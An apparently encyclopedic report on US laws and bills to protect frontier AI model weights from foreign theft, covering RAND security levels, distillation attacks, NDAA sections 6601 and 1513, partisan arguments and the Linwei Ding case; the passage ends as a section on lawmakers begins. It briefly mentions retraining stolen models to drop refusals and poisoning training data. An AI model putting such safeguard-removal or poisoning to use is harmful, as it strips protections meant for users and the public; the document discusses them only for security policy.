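# National security framing and cross-party support for laws protecting AI model weights

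## Model weights, theft and the kinds of law that could protect them

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats have both backed proposals to protect the weights of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) against theft by China and other foreign states, including some lawmakers who resist most other duties on AI developers. How much the two parties agree depends on what would be stolen and whom a particular law would bind.

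### What one copy is worth

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the file holding a leading model's weights is several terabytes, which makes copying it out of a company's network "non-trivial but possible". Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University centre on security and technology policy and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She told the senators that a thief gets the model's capabilities without needing the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. The thief can also modify the model or build on it.

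Model weights are attractive to thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a non-profit policy research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Those models are old now, and the ratio will have changed. A thief would still need computers to run the stolen model and would need to know its architecture, the design that the weights fit into, though RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The computing bill would be small for one hacker, but a government that wanted to serve millions of users would need a great many chips, so theft saves most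 but not all of the expense of a frontier model.

Nobody can undo such a theft, because once a copy is on machines outside the developer's control, the thief can duplicate it and pass it on. The theft is also hard to notice, since the developer still has its own file, and RAND observed that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but it cannot cut off a thief, who runs the model without monitoring and can retrain it to drop its refusals. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. For the same reason, guarding copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights, so laws on weight theft concern closed models.

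### Weight theft, distillation and know-how

Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a model's weights by an intruder or an insider. Congress and the companies often discuss it together with two other ways of taking a rival's work, but the three need different defences.

Distillation is the training of one model (the "student") on the answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"). Developers often do this with their own models; Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. A distillation attack is the same technique used on another company's model without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by the American developer Anthropic, accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are Anthropic's own claims, and it used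 them to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported. Even by its account, the companies obtained text by sending questions to a commercial service in breach of its terms, and did not break into a server.

A rival can learn a lot from such text, but it does not obtain the model itself. Toner told the senators that a competitor cannot copy a whole model through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of its own development. She also thought it unclear from public evidence how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign, which probably varies with the skill of the laboratory using the data.

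Algorithmic know-how covers the methods a company uses to design and train its models. It may fit into a few sentences, and researchers carry it in their heads when they change jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares its value to a thief with that of a weight file. A thief can use the file immediately, whereas know-how can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole the method before publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models. That advantage could be considerable, since better algorithms halved the computing needed for a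 given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate cited in the report.

A company can keep a weight file on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and a spy may pick it up by looking over a shoulder or listening to a conversation at a conference. Guarding weights and know-how does little to stop a customer from distilling the model by asking it millions of questions. Toner warned senators that too narrow a focus on distillation could draw effort away from other threats, including weight theft. Her warning also applies to legislation, since a bill against "AI theft" may address only one of these three threats.

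RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels for model weights, based on the kind of thief a company expects. Level 1 should withstand amateurs. Level 2 is meant for professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 for criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee. Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence services. Level 5 is meant for the few operations that the best-resourced states treat as top priorities. RAND's benchmark for such an operation, reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is roughly 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the upper ones. Some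 thought level 3 measures were enough against anybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Five legal forms

Congress could respond to the theft of model weights in at least five ways. The table ranks them by how much they would burden a developer. Its examples are all invented.

| Legal form | Who must act | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
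| Study or report | A government agency | The Secretary of Commerce shall report to Congress within a year on attempts to steal model weights. |
| Voluntary guidance | An agency; developers may ignore the result | The federal standards institute shall publish recommended protections for weight files. |
| Penalties on foreign thieves | The government, against the thief | The President shall freeze the US assets of any foreign company that steals an American model's weights. |
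| Procurement condition | Developers that sell to the government | The Pentagon shall buy AI only from companies that keep their weights on monitored, access-controlled servers. |
| Duty on every large developer | Every developer above a set size | A company that spends over $500 million on training a model shall protect its weights against foreign intelligence services or pay a fine. |

A developer does not have to do anything in response to a study, a guidance document or a sanctions law. A procurement condition binds only companies that want the government's business, and they can avoid it by giving up the contract. A security mandate in the full sense legally requires every large developer to protect its models and systems from unauthorized access, whoever its customers are. A safety mandate is a binding duty concerning what a model may do or cause, such as testing, audits or the ability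 to shut the model down. Both kinds of mandate are regulation, and both need a threshold, a regulator and some means of checking compliance.

The ranking is rough, because the burden also depends on how much protection a law requires. RAND's level 2 consists mainly of established industry practice applied across the company. Its level 5 requires eight independent layers of security. It also requires the weights to be stored on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. A general duty set at level 2 might well cost a large developer less than a Pentagon contract that required level 5.

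### The annual defence bill and the committees behind it

Most bills in Congress never become law, but Congress has enacted a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets annual US defence policy, for 65 fiscal years in a row through 2026. According to the non-partisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the act, members often use it to pass measures that belong to other committees, partly because it is enacted so regularly. They sometimes attach these measures as extra divisions of the act.

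The Congressional Research Service's companion *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the act's procedure. The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a version and amend it in sessions called markups. Each chamber then debates its bill, and the House has sometimes allowed hundreds of amendments, adopting many in batches. The sponsor of a measure on model weights can therefore try to place it in a committee's draft, or propose it as an amendment in committee or on the floor. Negotiators, mostly from the two armed services committees, usually settle the differences between the two bills in a conference report. Both chambers must approve that report without amendment before the act goes to the President.

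The final vote on the NDAA is a poor guide to what members think about AI. The act for fiscal 2025 ran to 794 pages, and a member who wanted its defence programmes had to accept the rest. The Senate committee also holds most of its markups behind closed doors, so the public may never learn who argued for a provision or who objected. Large majorities for the NDAA show that both parties could accept a measure on weights as part of a package, but not that it would have passed alone.

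It also matters which committee handles a bill. The armed services committees oversee defence, and they usually act through orders to the Pentagon and conditions on its suppliers. The intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. The foreign affairs committees deal with relations with other governments and, in the House, with export controls and many sanctions. Much of these committees' work concerns foreign adversaries. General AI regulation falls mostly to the commerce committees (Energy and Commerce in the House; Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate), which consider what companies owe to consumers and whether federal law should override state laws on the same subject (preemption).

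House practice reinforces this division of labour. To offer an NDAA amendment in committee that touches another committee's jurisdiction, a member typically has to bring a letter in which that committee's chair waives the right to examine it. An instruction to the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, is unlikely to need the commerce committee's consent, but a duty on every large AI developer very probably would, and the chair could refuse. The procedure therefore makes studies, guidance and procurement conditions easier to pass through the defence bill than a general mandate, whatever members believe. The fiscal 2026 act fits this pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists measures in the act for the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies,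 including security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys and guidance against theft by foreign states.

### Framing and text

National security framing means presenting a measure as defence of the country against foreign adversaries, rather than as protection of the public from the technology or its makers. The term refers to the arguments people make for a measure, which can differ a lot from what its text covers.

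The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, opens by describing foreign entities' acquisition of American model capabilities, "such as model weights", as a threat to national security. Its operative definition is narrower and describes distillation. A "model extraction attack" means extracting a closed model's capabilities, in order to build or improve another model, through queries that evade access controls, rely on false credentials or break the owner's terms. This would seem to exclude a spy who copied the weight file from a server without querying the model. The bill would also seem to exclude an American company that distilled a competitor's model, because it targets only foreign persons. But it extends beyond China, the usual focus of discussion, since any foreign company that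 carries out such an attack counts as an "entity of concern", even if it comes from an allied country.

The bill combines a required assessment with possible sanctions. The Secretary of State must complete the assessment within 180 days. It includes consultation with American developers that have suffered attacks, though they may decline to take part. According to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), which drew on a draft, the bill would also prompt the government to consider sanctions through the Commerce Department's blacklist and the President's emergency economic powers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously on April 22, 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The vote is strong evidence that the parties agree on punishing foreign companies, but it does not show whether they agree on duties for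 American ones.

A law can also protect against more threats than its supporters mention. Suppose Congress required developers to guard their weights against Chinese intelligence, and supporters spoke only of China. Companies that complied would also be better protected against criminal gangs and their own disgruntled staff, because each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it. These measures would work the same way if the sponsors had argued for them as consumer protection. They would not affect what the developer chose to do with the model or what the model did for paying customers.

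## What Congress enacted in December 2025

Congress came closest to a weight-security law in the NDAA for fiscal 2026. The Senate approved the final text on December 17, 2025, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), and the act became law the next day. Two of its sections bear directly on the theft of AI models. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to write voluntary security guidance. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework and make compliance a condition of its AI contracts. Neither section imposes a new duty on developers that do not sell to the Pentagon.

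### Section 6601: guidance from the NSA

Besides gathering intelligence, the NSA publishes advice on defending computer systems, and its Artificial Intelligence Security Center does this for AI. Congress wrote the center into law in the defence act for fiscal 2025. The provision was one of the few emerging-technology measures to survive that year's negotiations, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act amends that law and requires the NSA's director to develop guidance to defend AI "from technology theft by nation-state adversaries", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025).

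The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, focusing on cybersecurity and on problems unique to protecting such technology. It must also identify the parts of the supply chain and the development process that an adversary could exploit to advance its own AI or compromise American systems, and include strategies for preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks.

The director must consider sabotage as well as theft in the guidance. A saboteur may alter a weight file or poison a model's training data so that the model later fails or misbehaves. The section's reference to the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems also covers both threats, since theft breaches confidentiality, tampering damages integrity, and an attack that takes a model offline removes availability. Strict limits on who can copy a weight file hinder theft, but a developer worried about tampering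 also has to check its training data and the finished model.

The NSA has considerable freedom in how it carries out the task. Section 6601 sets no deadline. The director "may" work with companies and researchers on a voluntary basis and may offer them computing resources. The director must publish the guidance, but may do so at a classified level and share it only with recipients the director considers appropriate. The section does not mention model weights, and its amendments do not define "technology theft", "advanced" AI or "nation-state adversaries". Guidance that dealt mainly with chip supply chains might satisfy the text, although any competent account of AI theft would have to discuss weights.

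### The fuller plan in H.R. 3919

Two Republicans, Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar, and two Democrats, Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi, had introduced a more demanding version on June 11, 2025 as H.R. 3919, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). It would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". The table compares the bill with the enacted section.

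| | H.R. 3919, as introduced | Section 6601, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "Nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft" | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Harm | Theft, with a broad definition | Theft, without a definition, and sabotage |
| AI covered | Systems with "critical capabilities" that would pose a grave threat if stolen, with examples | "Advanced" AI technologies, without a definition or examples |
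| Model weights | Mentioned in the definition of theft and in the study of a government project | Not mentioned |
| Direct government involvement | Study of which security levels would need it, and of how a secure government project might work | No study |
| Contact with developers | Required, including interviews and visits to facilities | Optional for the NSA and voluntary for companies |
| Deadlines | First report in 90 days, final report in 270 days | None |
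| Public version | Required for the final report | Not required |
| Regulation | Clause stating that the study of security levels authorizes no regulation or enforcement | No such clause |

H.R. 3919 covers a wider range of attackers than the enacted section. Its second category could include a rich criminal syndicate with no tie to any government. Its definition of theft is also wide enough to cover all three ways of taking a rival's work. The definition applies to model weights and "core algorithmic insights", and the means of theft include insiders and the "exploitation of public interfaces", which seems to cover distillation attacks. The enacted section is wider only in covering sabotage, which H.R. 3919 does not mention.

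The House bill also ties protection to what a system can do. Its examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, cyber offence, persuasion, research and development, "model autonomy" and "self-improvement". Model autonomy is roughly a system's ability to act over long periods without human direction, and self-improvement its ability to help build better versions of itself. Both also concern people who worry about AI for reasons unrelated to espionage. Unlike section 6601, the House bill would have required an intelligence agency to judge how dangerous commercial models had become, because the NSA's director would have had to determine which capabilities were grave enough to count.

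The most ambitious part of H.R. 3919 was its study of government involvement, which related to RAND's doubt that a company could reach the highest security level alone. The NSA would have had to identify the security levels, if any, at which the government would need to be substantially involved in "the development or oversight of highly advanced AI systems". It would also have had to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a secure government environment, with security clearances for staff, protection for model weights and measures against espionage. It was to seek help from a federally funded research centre with experience of securing AI models against states, a description that fits RAND.

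A lawmaker who opposes AI regulation could easily see a government study of "oversight" as the start of regulation. The sponsors probably added the clause on regulation for that reason, and it applies only to the bill's question of security levels. Section 6601 includes no such study, so it has little need for the clause. Omitting the clause does not give the NSA any power over developers, because the section only authorizes advice.

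### The Senate companion and the drafting history

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, who both sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a Senate bill with the same name in November 2025. Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* describes H.R. 3919 as its companion, meaning a matching bill in the other chamber, but the two differ in emphasis. Kelly's summary refers to "theft or sabotage by foreign actors" and to weaknesses in the AI supply chain. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* reported that the text still called for a playbook, with measures to protect model weights and counter insider threats. The NSA was to interview experts, visit facilities and work with other agencies and national laboratories. Neither account mentions the capability list, a study of a government-run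 project, deadlines for reports or a clause on regulation.

The drafting history of Section 6601 is more complicated than negotiators taking H.R. 3919 and cutting it down.

The House Intelligence Committee adopted the playbook with few changes as Section 411 of H.R. 5167, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The committee lengthened the deadlines to 180 days for the first report and one year for the final one, and listed departments for the NSA to consult, including the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It kept the capability list, the study of government involvement and the clause on regulation. The full plan was still in the bill when the committee reported it on November 28, 2025, three weeks before the NDAA became law.

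The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had first proposed something different. Its July 2025 report on its own bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), describes a Section 607 that would have had the NSA's center set up a research test-bed for security partnerships with frontier AI companies. The description includes neither a playbook nor guidance on theft.

Section 6601 shares phrases with all of these. H.R. 3919 also contains the term "technology theft" and the idea of listing components that would speed an adversary's progress if it got access to them. The references to sabotage and the supply chain, and the sequence "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover", correspond to Kelly's summary of the Senate bill. The permission to offer computing resources to outside partners may be left over from the test-bed. The negotiators could have worked from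 the Young-Kelly text, or from an earlier Senate draft on which Young and Kelly also drew. In either case, their starting draft may never have included some of the features that Section 6601 lacks. The only firm conclusion is that the House committee's playbook did not become law.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* does not settle the matter, because it discusses neither Section 6601 nor the playbook. The statement presents the result of the talks between the two intelligence committees, and under the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) it has the same legal effect as the explanation that accompanies a conference report. Its only reference to model weights concerns the inspection of AI systems that intelligence agencies are considering using. The committees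 also wrote a classified annex on the scope and intent of their decisions, so the NSA may have instructions that the public cannot see. Pressure from developers, dislike of a government-run AI project and a wish for a shorter text are possible reasons for the outcome, but the public record does not favour any of them.

An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 revived the idea of a government project. It called for an assessment of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop highly advanced AI. It also called for a definition of AI systems whose critical capabilities would pose a grave threat if adversaries stole them, in wording nearly identical to that of H.R. 3919.

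### Section 1513: rules for Pentagon contractors

Section 1513 has more force than the NSA guidance because it leads to contract terms. The Pentagon must first write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it acquires. It must then amend its procurement regulations, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow those practices. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) shows that the requirement covers all contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. If a developer sold the Pentagon a model that ran in another company's data centre, both companies would be bound. Their duties could differ, since the Pentagon is supposed to fit its requirements to the task each contractor performs.

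Unlike Section 6601, this section mentions model weights. It covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires and all the associated components, including source code, "numerical parameters (including model weights)", training data and details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system. It is less clear whether the section covers distillation. The framework must address "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data, but the section does not specifically mention customers who query a model to imitate it.

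The text also does not mention China or nation-states. It uses the term "cyber threat actors", and it requires the framework to address tampering, poisoned data, counterfeit parts and insider threats. The item on insiders mentions the Department of Defense's workforce but not contractors' employees. The list is not exhaustive, however, and a framework that ignored an AI company's staff would leave out one of the likelier ways to gain access to its weights.

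The Pentagon must set security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the best attackers most. For these, the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the legal term for government systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces and handling classified information. Many of those systems run on closed networks, while a commercial model may answer questions from millions of members of the public, so the Pentagon will have to decide what "similar" protection means for such a model.

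These rules might also protect a company's commercial business, since a developer may serve the Pentagon and its other customers from the same weights. If the Pentagon buys such a model, the rules, read literally, would protect the weights wherever the contractor keeps them, because they are a component of a system that the Pentagon has acquired. A procurement condition could then have much the same effect as a security mandate, at least for developers with defence contracts. However, the Pentagon could limit the rules to copies held on separate government servers, since Section 1513 calls for "narrowly tailored" requirements. It might also argue that it has only bought a service and has not acquired the model.

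*CMMC For AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects effects well beyond defence because the Pentagon buys so much that its contract terms may become de facto standards for the industry. That is plausible for developers that want to keep the Pentagon as a customer, since running two levels of security is expensive, but less plausible for a company willing to give up the business. The public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026 shows that a leading developer is not certain to remain a supplier.

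Congress also required the Secretary of Defense, when writing the contract rules, to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits. This instruction makes the section easier for an accelerationist lawmaker to accept, because it gives officials a statutory reason to reject burdensome rules. But its reach is limited, since it applies to the contract rules, while the strict tier is part of the framework, which must include it regardless. If the Pentagon wanted to move fast, it could still write a demanding top tier and place very few models in it.

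Section 1513 seems to have come from the Senate. GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a market analysis for government contractors, lists a Section 1627 with the same subject and nearly the same title in the bill the Senate passed in October 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours safeguards on AI, claims some credit for the section. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, ARI says it "directly advocated for" Section 1513, arguing that procurement rules give vendors a market incentive to build in security and protect against model theft. Support for the section therefore extended beyond opponents of regulation. ARI also welcomed other parts of the act that require the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses.

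### The partnership that fell out

Section 1621 of the Senate's defence bill would also have created a public-private cybersecurity partnership to protect highly capable AI systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill with such a partnership by 26 votes to 1 in a closed session on July 9, 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *Senate bill features strategy on protecting defense critical infrastructure from cyberattacks*). The full Senate kept the partnership when it passed the bill in October. GovWin lists no counterpart among the House bill's cybersecurity provisions.

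The partnership is missing from the enacted law's title on cyberspace. The Congressional Research Service describes each section of that title, and none matches the partnership. Parts of the idea may survive in two other provisions. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to seek help from industry and academia in writing its framework, through a "new or existing mechanism for public-private partnerships", and Section 6601 lets the NSA work with companies. But these provisions concern the preparation of guidance and rules, and they do not create a standing body in which the government and developers would defend models together.

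The 26-1 vote was on the whole defence bill, so it is little evidence of support for the partnership in particular. The partnership's removal is not clear evidence of opposition, because negotiators drop many provisions that have support in only one chamber, and they may have thought the NSA's voluntary collaboration was enough. Still, a proposal for cooperation that imposed no general duty on developers passed committee and the full Senate but did not reach the President.

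### What the agencies have done so far

By late July 2026 the NSA had announced no guidance under Section 6601, which sets no deadline. The newest item in the NSA's AI news list on July 26 was dated December 3, 2025, two weeks before the act became law, and concerned the use of AI in industrial control systems. Earlier items included joint guidance from May 2025 on securing the data used to train and operate AI. The list is reasonable evidence that the NSA had released no general public guide to preventing AI theft by that date. The NSA could still have produced a classified document or sent one privately to selected developers, and Section 6601 would allow either.

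Section 1513 did set one deadline. The Pentagon had to report its progress to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) listed the deadline in *The NDAA*, a legal commentary published that July, but did not report whether the Pentagon had met it. The Pentagon need not publish the update, so this omission is weak evidence that it missed the deadline. The update only had to describe the status of the work, so an accurate statement that little had happened would have complied.

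There is no sign that the Pentagon had proposed contract rules by July 2026. Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as something to monitor, and advised experts to watch for requests for information, an early step in consulting industry. Section 1513 sets no date for the framework or the rules. It only requires the framework to include a plan with timelines and milestones, so the Pentagon will choose its own schedule. Crowell & Moring pointed to the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, which Congress began in the fiscal 2020 act and the Pentagon finalized only in autumn 2025. The AI framework is supposed to extend existing schemes such as that one, which may save time.

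Congress gave the Pentagon firm deadlines for protecting the AI it uses, but none for setting binding rules for the companies that build it. Section 1512 covers the security of AI used within the department and required a department-wide policy within 180 days, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* gives August 31, 2026 as the due date for a full report on threats and protective measures.

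Other orders push the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as intended. Basumallik and colleagues contrast the memo with the balancing that Section 1513 requires, and read it as a sign of how the Pentagon will probably strike that balance. On June 5, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. That period ended on October 3, but the officials who handle AI contracts can set their own deadline for securing those models.

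## The case for protecting American models from foreign rivals and mandating little else

Many backers of weight security want Washington to stop foreign states from stealing American AI and otherwise leave developers alone. Their case rests on the United States' lead over China. Representative Darin LaHood, who sponsored H.R. 3919, told Fox News (*Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*) that the country was ahead, "but not by much". He expected the winner of the AI race to gain great economic influence and an advantage in warfare and cybersecurity. John Moolenaar, who co-sponsored the bill and chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in a statement published by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that "the U.S. must win the AI race".

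### The argument from the American lead

If the lead matters that much, weight theft is an unusually easy way to lose it, since a rival that copies the weights avoids most of the cost of training and nobody can take the copy back. LaHood had no doubt that the United States would win a fair contest, but he said of China: "They cheat, they steal, they take our intellectual property." On this view, American researchers could lose their advantage to one successful break-in, however good their work was.

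Even firm believers in small government expect Washington to defend the country against foreign states. An AI company can hire guards and security engineers, but it cannot intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications, freeze a thief's assets or prosecute a spy. RAND also doubts that any company could reach the highest security level alone. A lawmaker who favours counter-espionage help for a company that builds fighter aircraft can therefore favour NSA advice for AI developers for the same reason.

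The rest of the argument is that a safety mandate can delay a developer's new models, while security protects the ones it has already built. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals. A law that delayed each new model by two months for testing would cut the lead to six months, and theft of the newest weights would eliminate it, at least for that model. Someone who cares mainly about the lead has reason to oppose the law, and more reason to worry about theft.

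The example makes the argument look stronger than it is. A company can train its next model while the government tests the last one, so a two-month delay in release need not delay research by two months. A thief with the weights still has to build the next model. Security also takes time, because researchers work more slowly when few of them can reach the weights, and Congress acknowledged such drawbacks in Section 1513. The difference between security and safety mandates is therefore one of degree. Supporters can still answer that time spent on security helps keep the lead, while time spent on testing needs some other justification.

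### Why the two attitudes fit together

A lawmaker can want government help with AI security and oppose government testing of AI without much inconsistency, because the weights are the property of the company that trained them. A law against copying them without permission protects that property, as a burglary law protects a home, and barely regulates the AI industry. But a safety mandate limits what a company may do with its own model.

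The same principle explains how the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, can support both open release and security. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), encourages developers to publish model weights for anyone in the world to download, but also calls for protecting American AI from intruders and insiders. Publishing capable weights would be a mistake if the only aim were to keep them out of China. But the plan leaves the decision on release "fundamentally up to the developer", so developers may publish their own weights even though others may not steal them.

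Property rights, however, are a stronger argument for sanctions, prosecutions and free advice than for a security mandate, which would tell American companies how to protect their own property. Burglary laws, similarly, punish thieves without requiring anyone to buy a good lock. A lawmaker who reasons this way could accept most of what Congress enacted in December 2025 and still vote against a security requirement for every large developer.

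Rivalry with China is a reason to go beyond ordinary property law. When one American company steals from another, the courts can usually deal with it. Moolenaar called AI "a strategic asset vital to America's economic and national security", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI*. Governments do not normally rely on lawsuits to protect strategic assets. The rivalry is also an argument against safety mandates, since an American testing law would not slow developers in China.

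Some supporters add that Washington tends to act too late. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to deal with the consequences. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities extracted from American models. It also finds that American businesses choose Chinese models because they cost less, perform near the frontier and are easy to customize, and that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative. Better protection of closed American models would do little to solve that problem, except where the Chinese models depend on theft.

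The costs also fall mainly on foreigners. Bill Huizenga's bill on distillation, for example, threatens only foreign companies with sanctions. Huizenga told Bloomberg that "it is critical we prevent China from stealing these technological advancements", referring to the cyber capabilities of American models. An American developer loses nothing when Washington blacklists a Chinese competitor, and it may well gain customers. A lawmaker who has promised not to burden American business can therefore easily support such a bill. LaHood, however, also introduced a bill to tighten export controls on chips, and American chipmakers lose sales when the government limits whom they can supply.

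### What thieves are known to have taken

Supporters of this position can cite the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. An FBI official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

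Evidence at trial showed that between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by reproducing Google's system with some changes. In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he moved the files to his personal computer.

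The documents described Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The Justice Department did not mention model weights. The material it described would not have let Ding run a Google model, although it might have helped him build a system for training and running his own. A weights file of several terabytes would also be harder to steal than two thousand pages of documents. The case is therefore good evidence that insiders steal AI secrets, but only indirect evidence about the theft of weights.

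The Ding case has since become weaker evidence of state espionage. On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that Chhabria found too little evidence of either between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, after the uploads. The application may show what he wanted by then, but it is weaker evidence of his purpose when he took the files.

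On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the offence, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Each trade secret count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, and *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) put the number of Chinese entities sanctioned at five. The government could thus penalize foreign companies even after it had failed to prove espionage in court. A sentence of under a year for a theft on this scale may also persuade some lawmakers that prosecution deters too little and that developers need help to prevent theft.

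No public record shows a foreign state stealing the weights of a frontier model. Few thefts of weights by other malicious actors are known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation. The US government's main public accusations against China concern distillation. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier systems, according to TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation in September.

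This silence is only weak evidence that no state has succeeded, because a skilled intruder leaves few traces and a company that discovered a theft might keep it quiet. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. That he had to ask by letter suggests that Congress has no routine way of learning about such attempts.

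State theft of frontier model weights is undocumented, which is a problem for anyone who wants weights protected but rejects safety mandates because the harms they address are speculative. The best reply is that foreign intelligence services have stolen other valuable technology for decades and would have an obvious motive to steal weights. A lawmaker could reasonably act on that record without waiting for a confirmed case, but it would then be inconsistent to demand a confirmed disaster before considering any other AI risk.

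### Six lawmakers' records

People often say that supporters of weight security include accelerationist lawmakers, who want faster AI development and generally oppose safety mandates. The obvious test of whether a lawmaker fits that description is their position on the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

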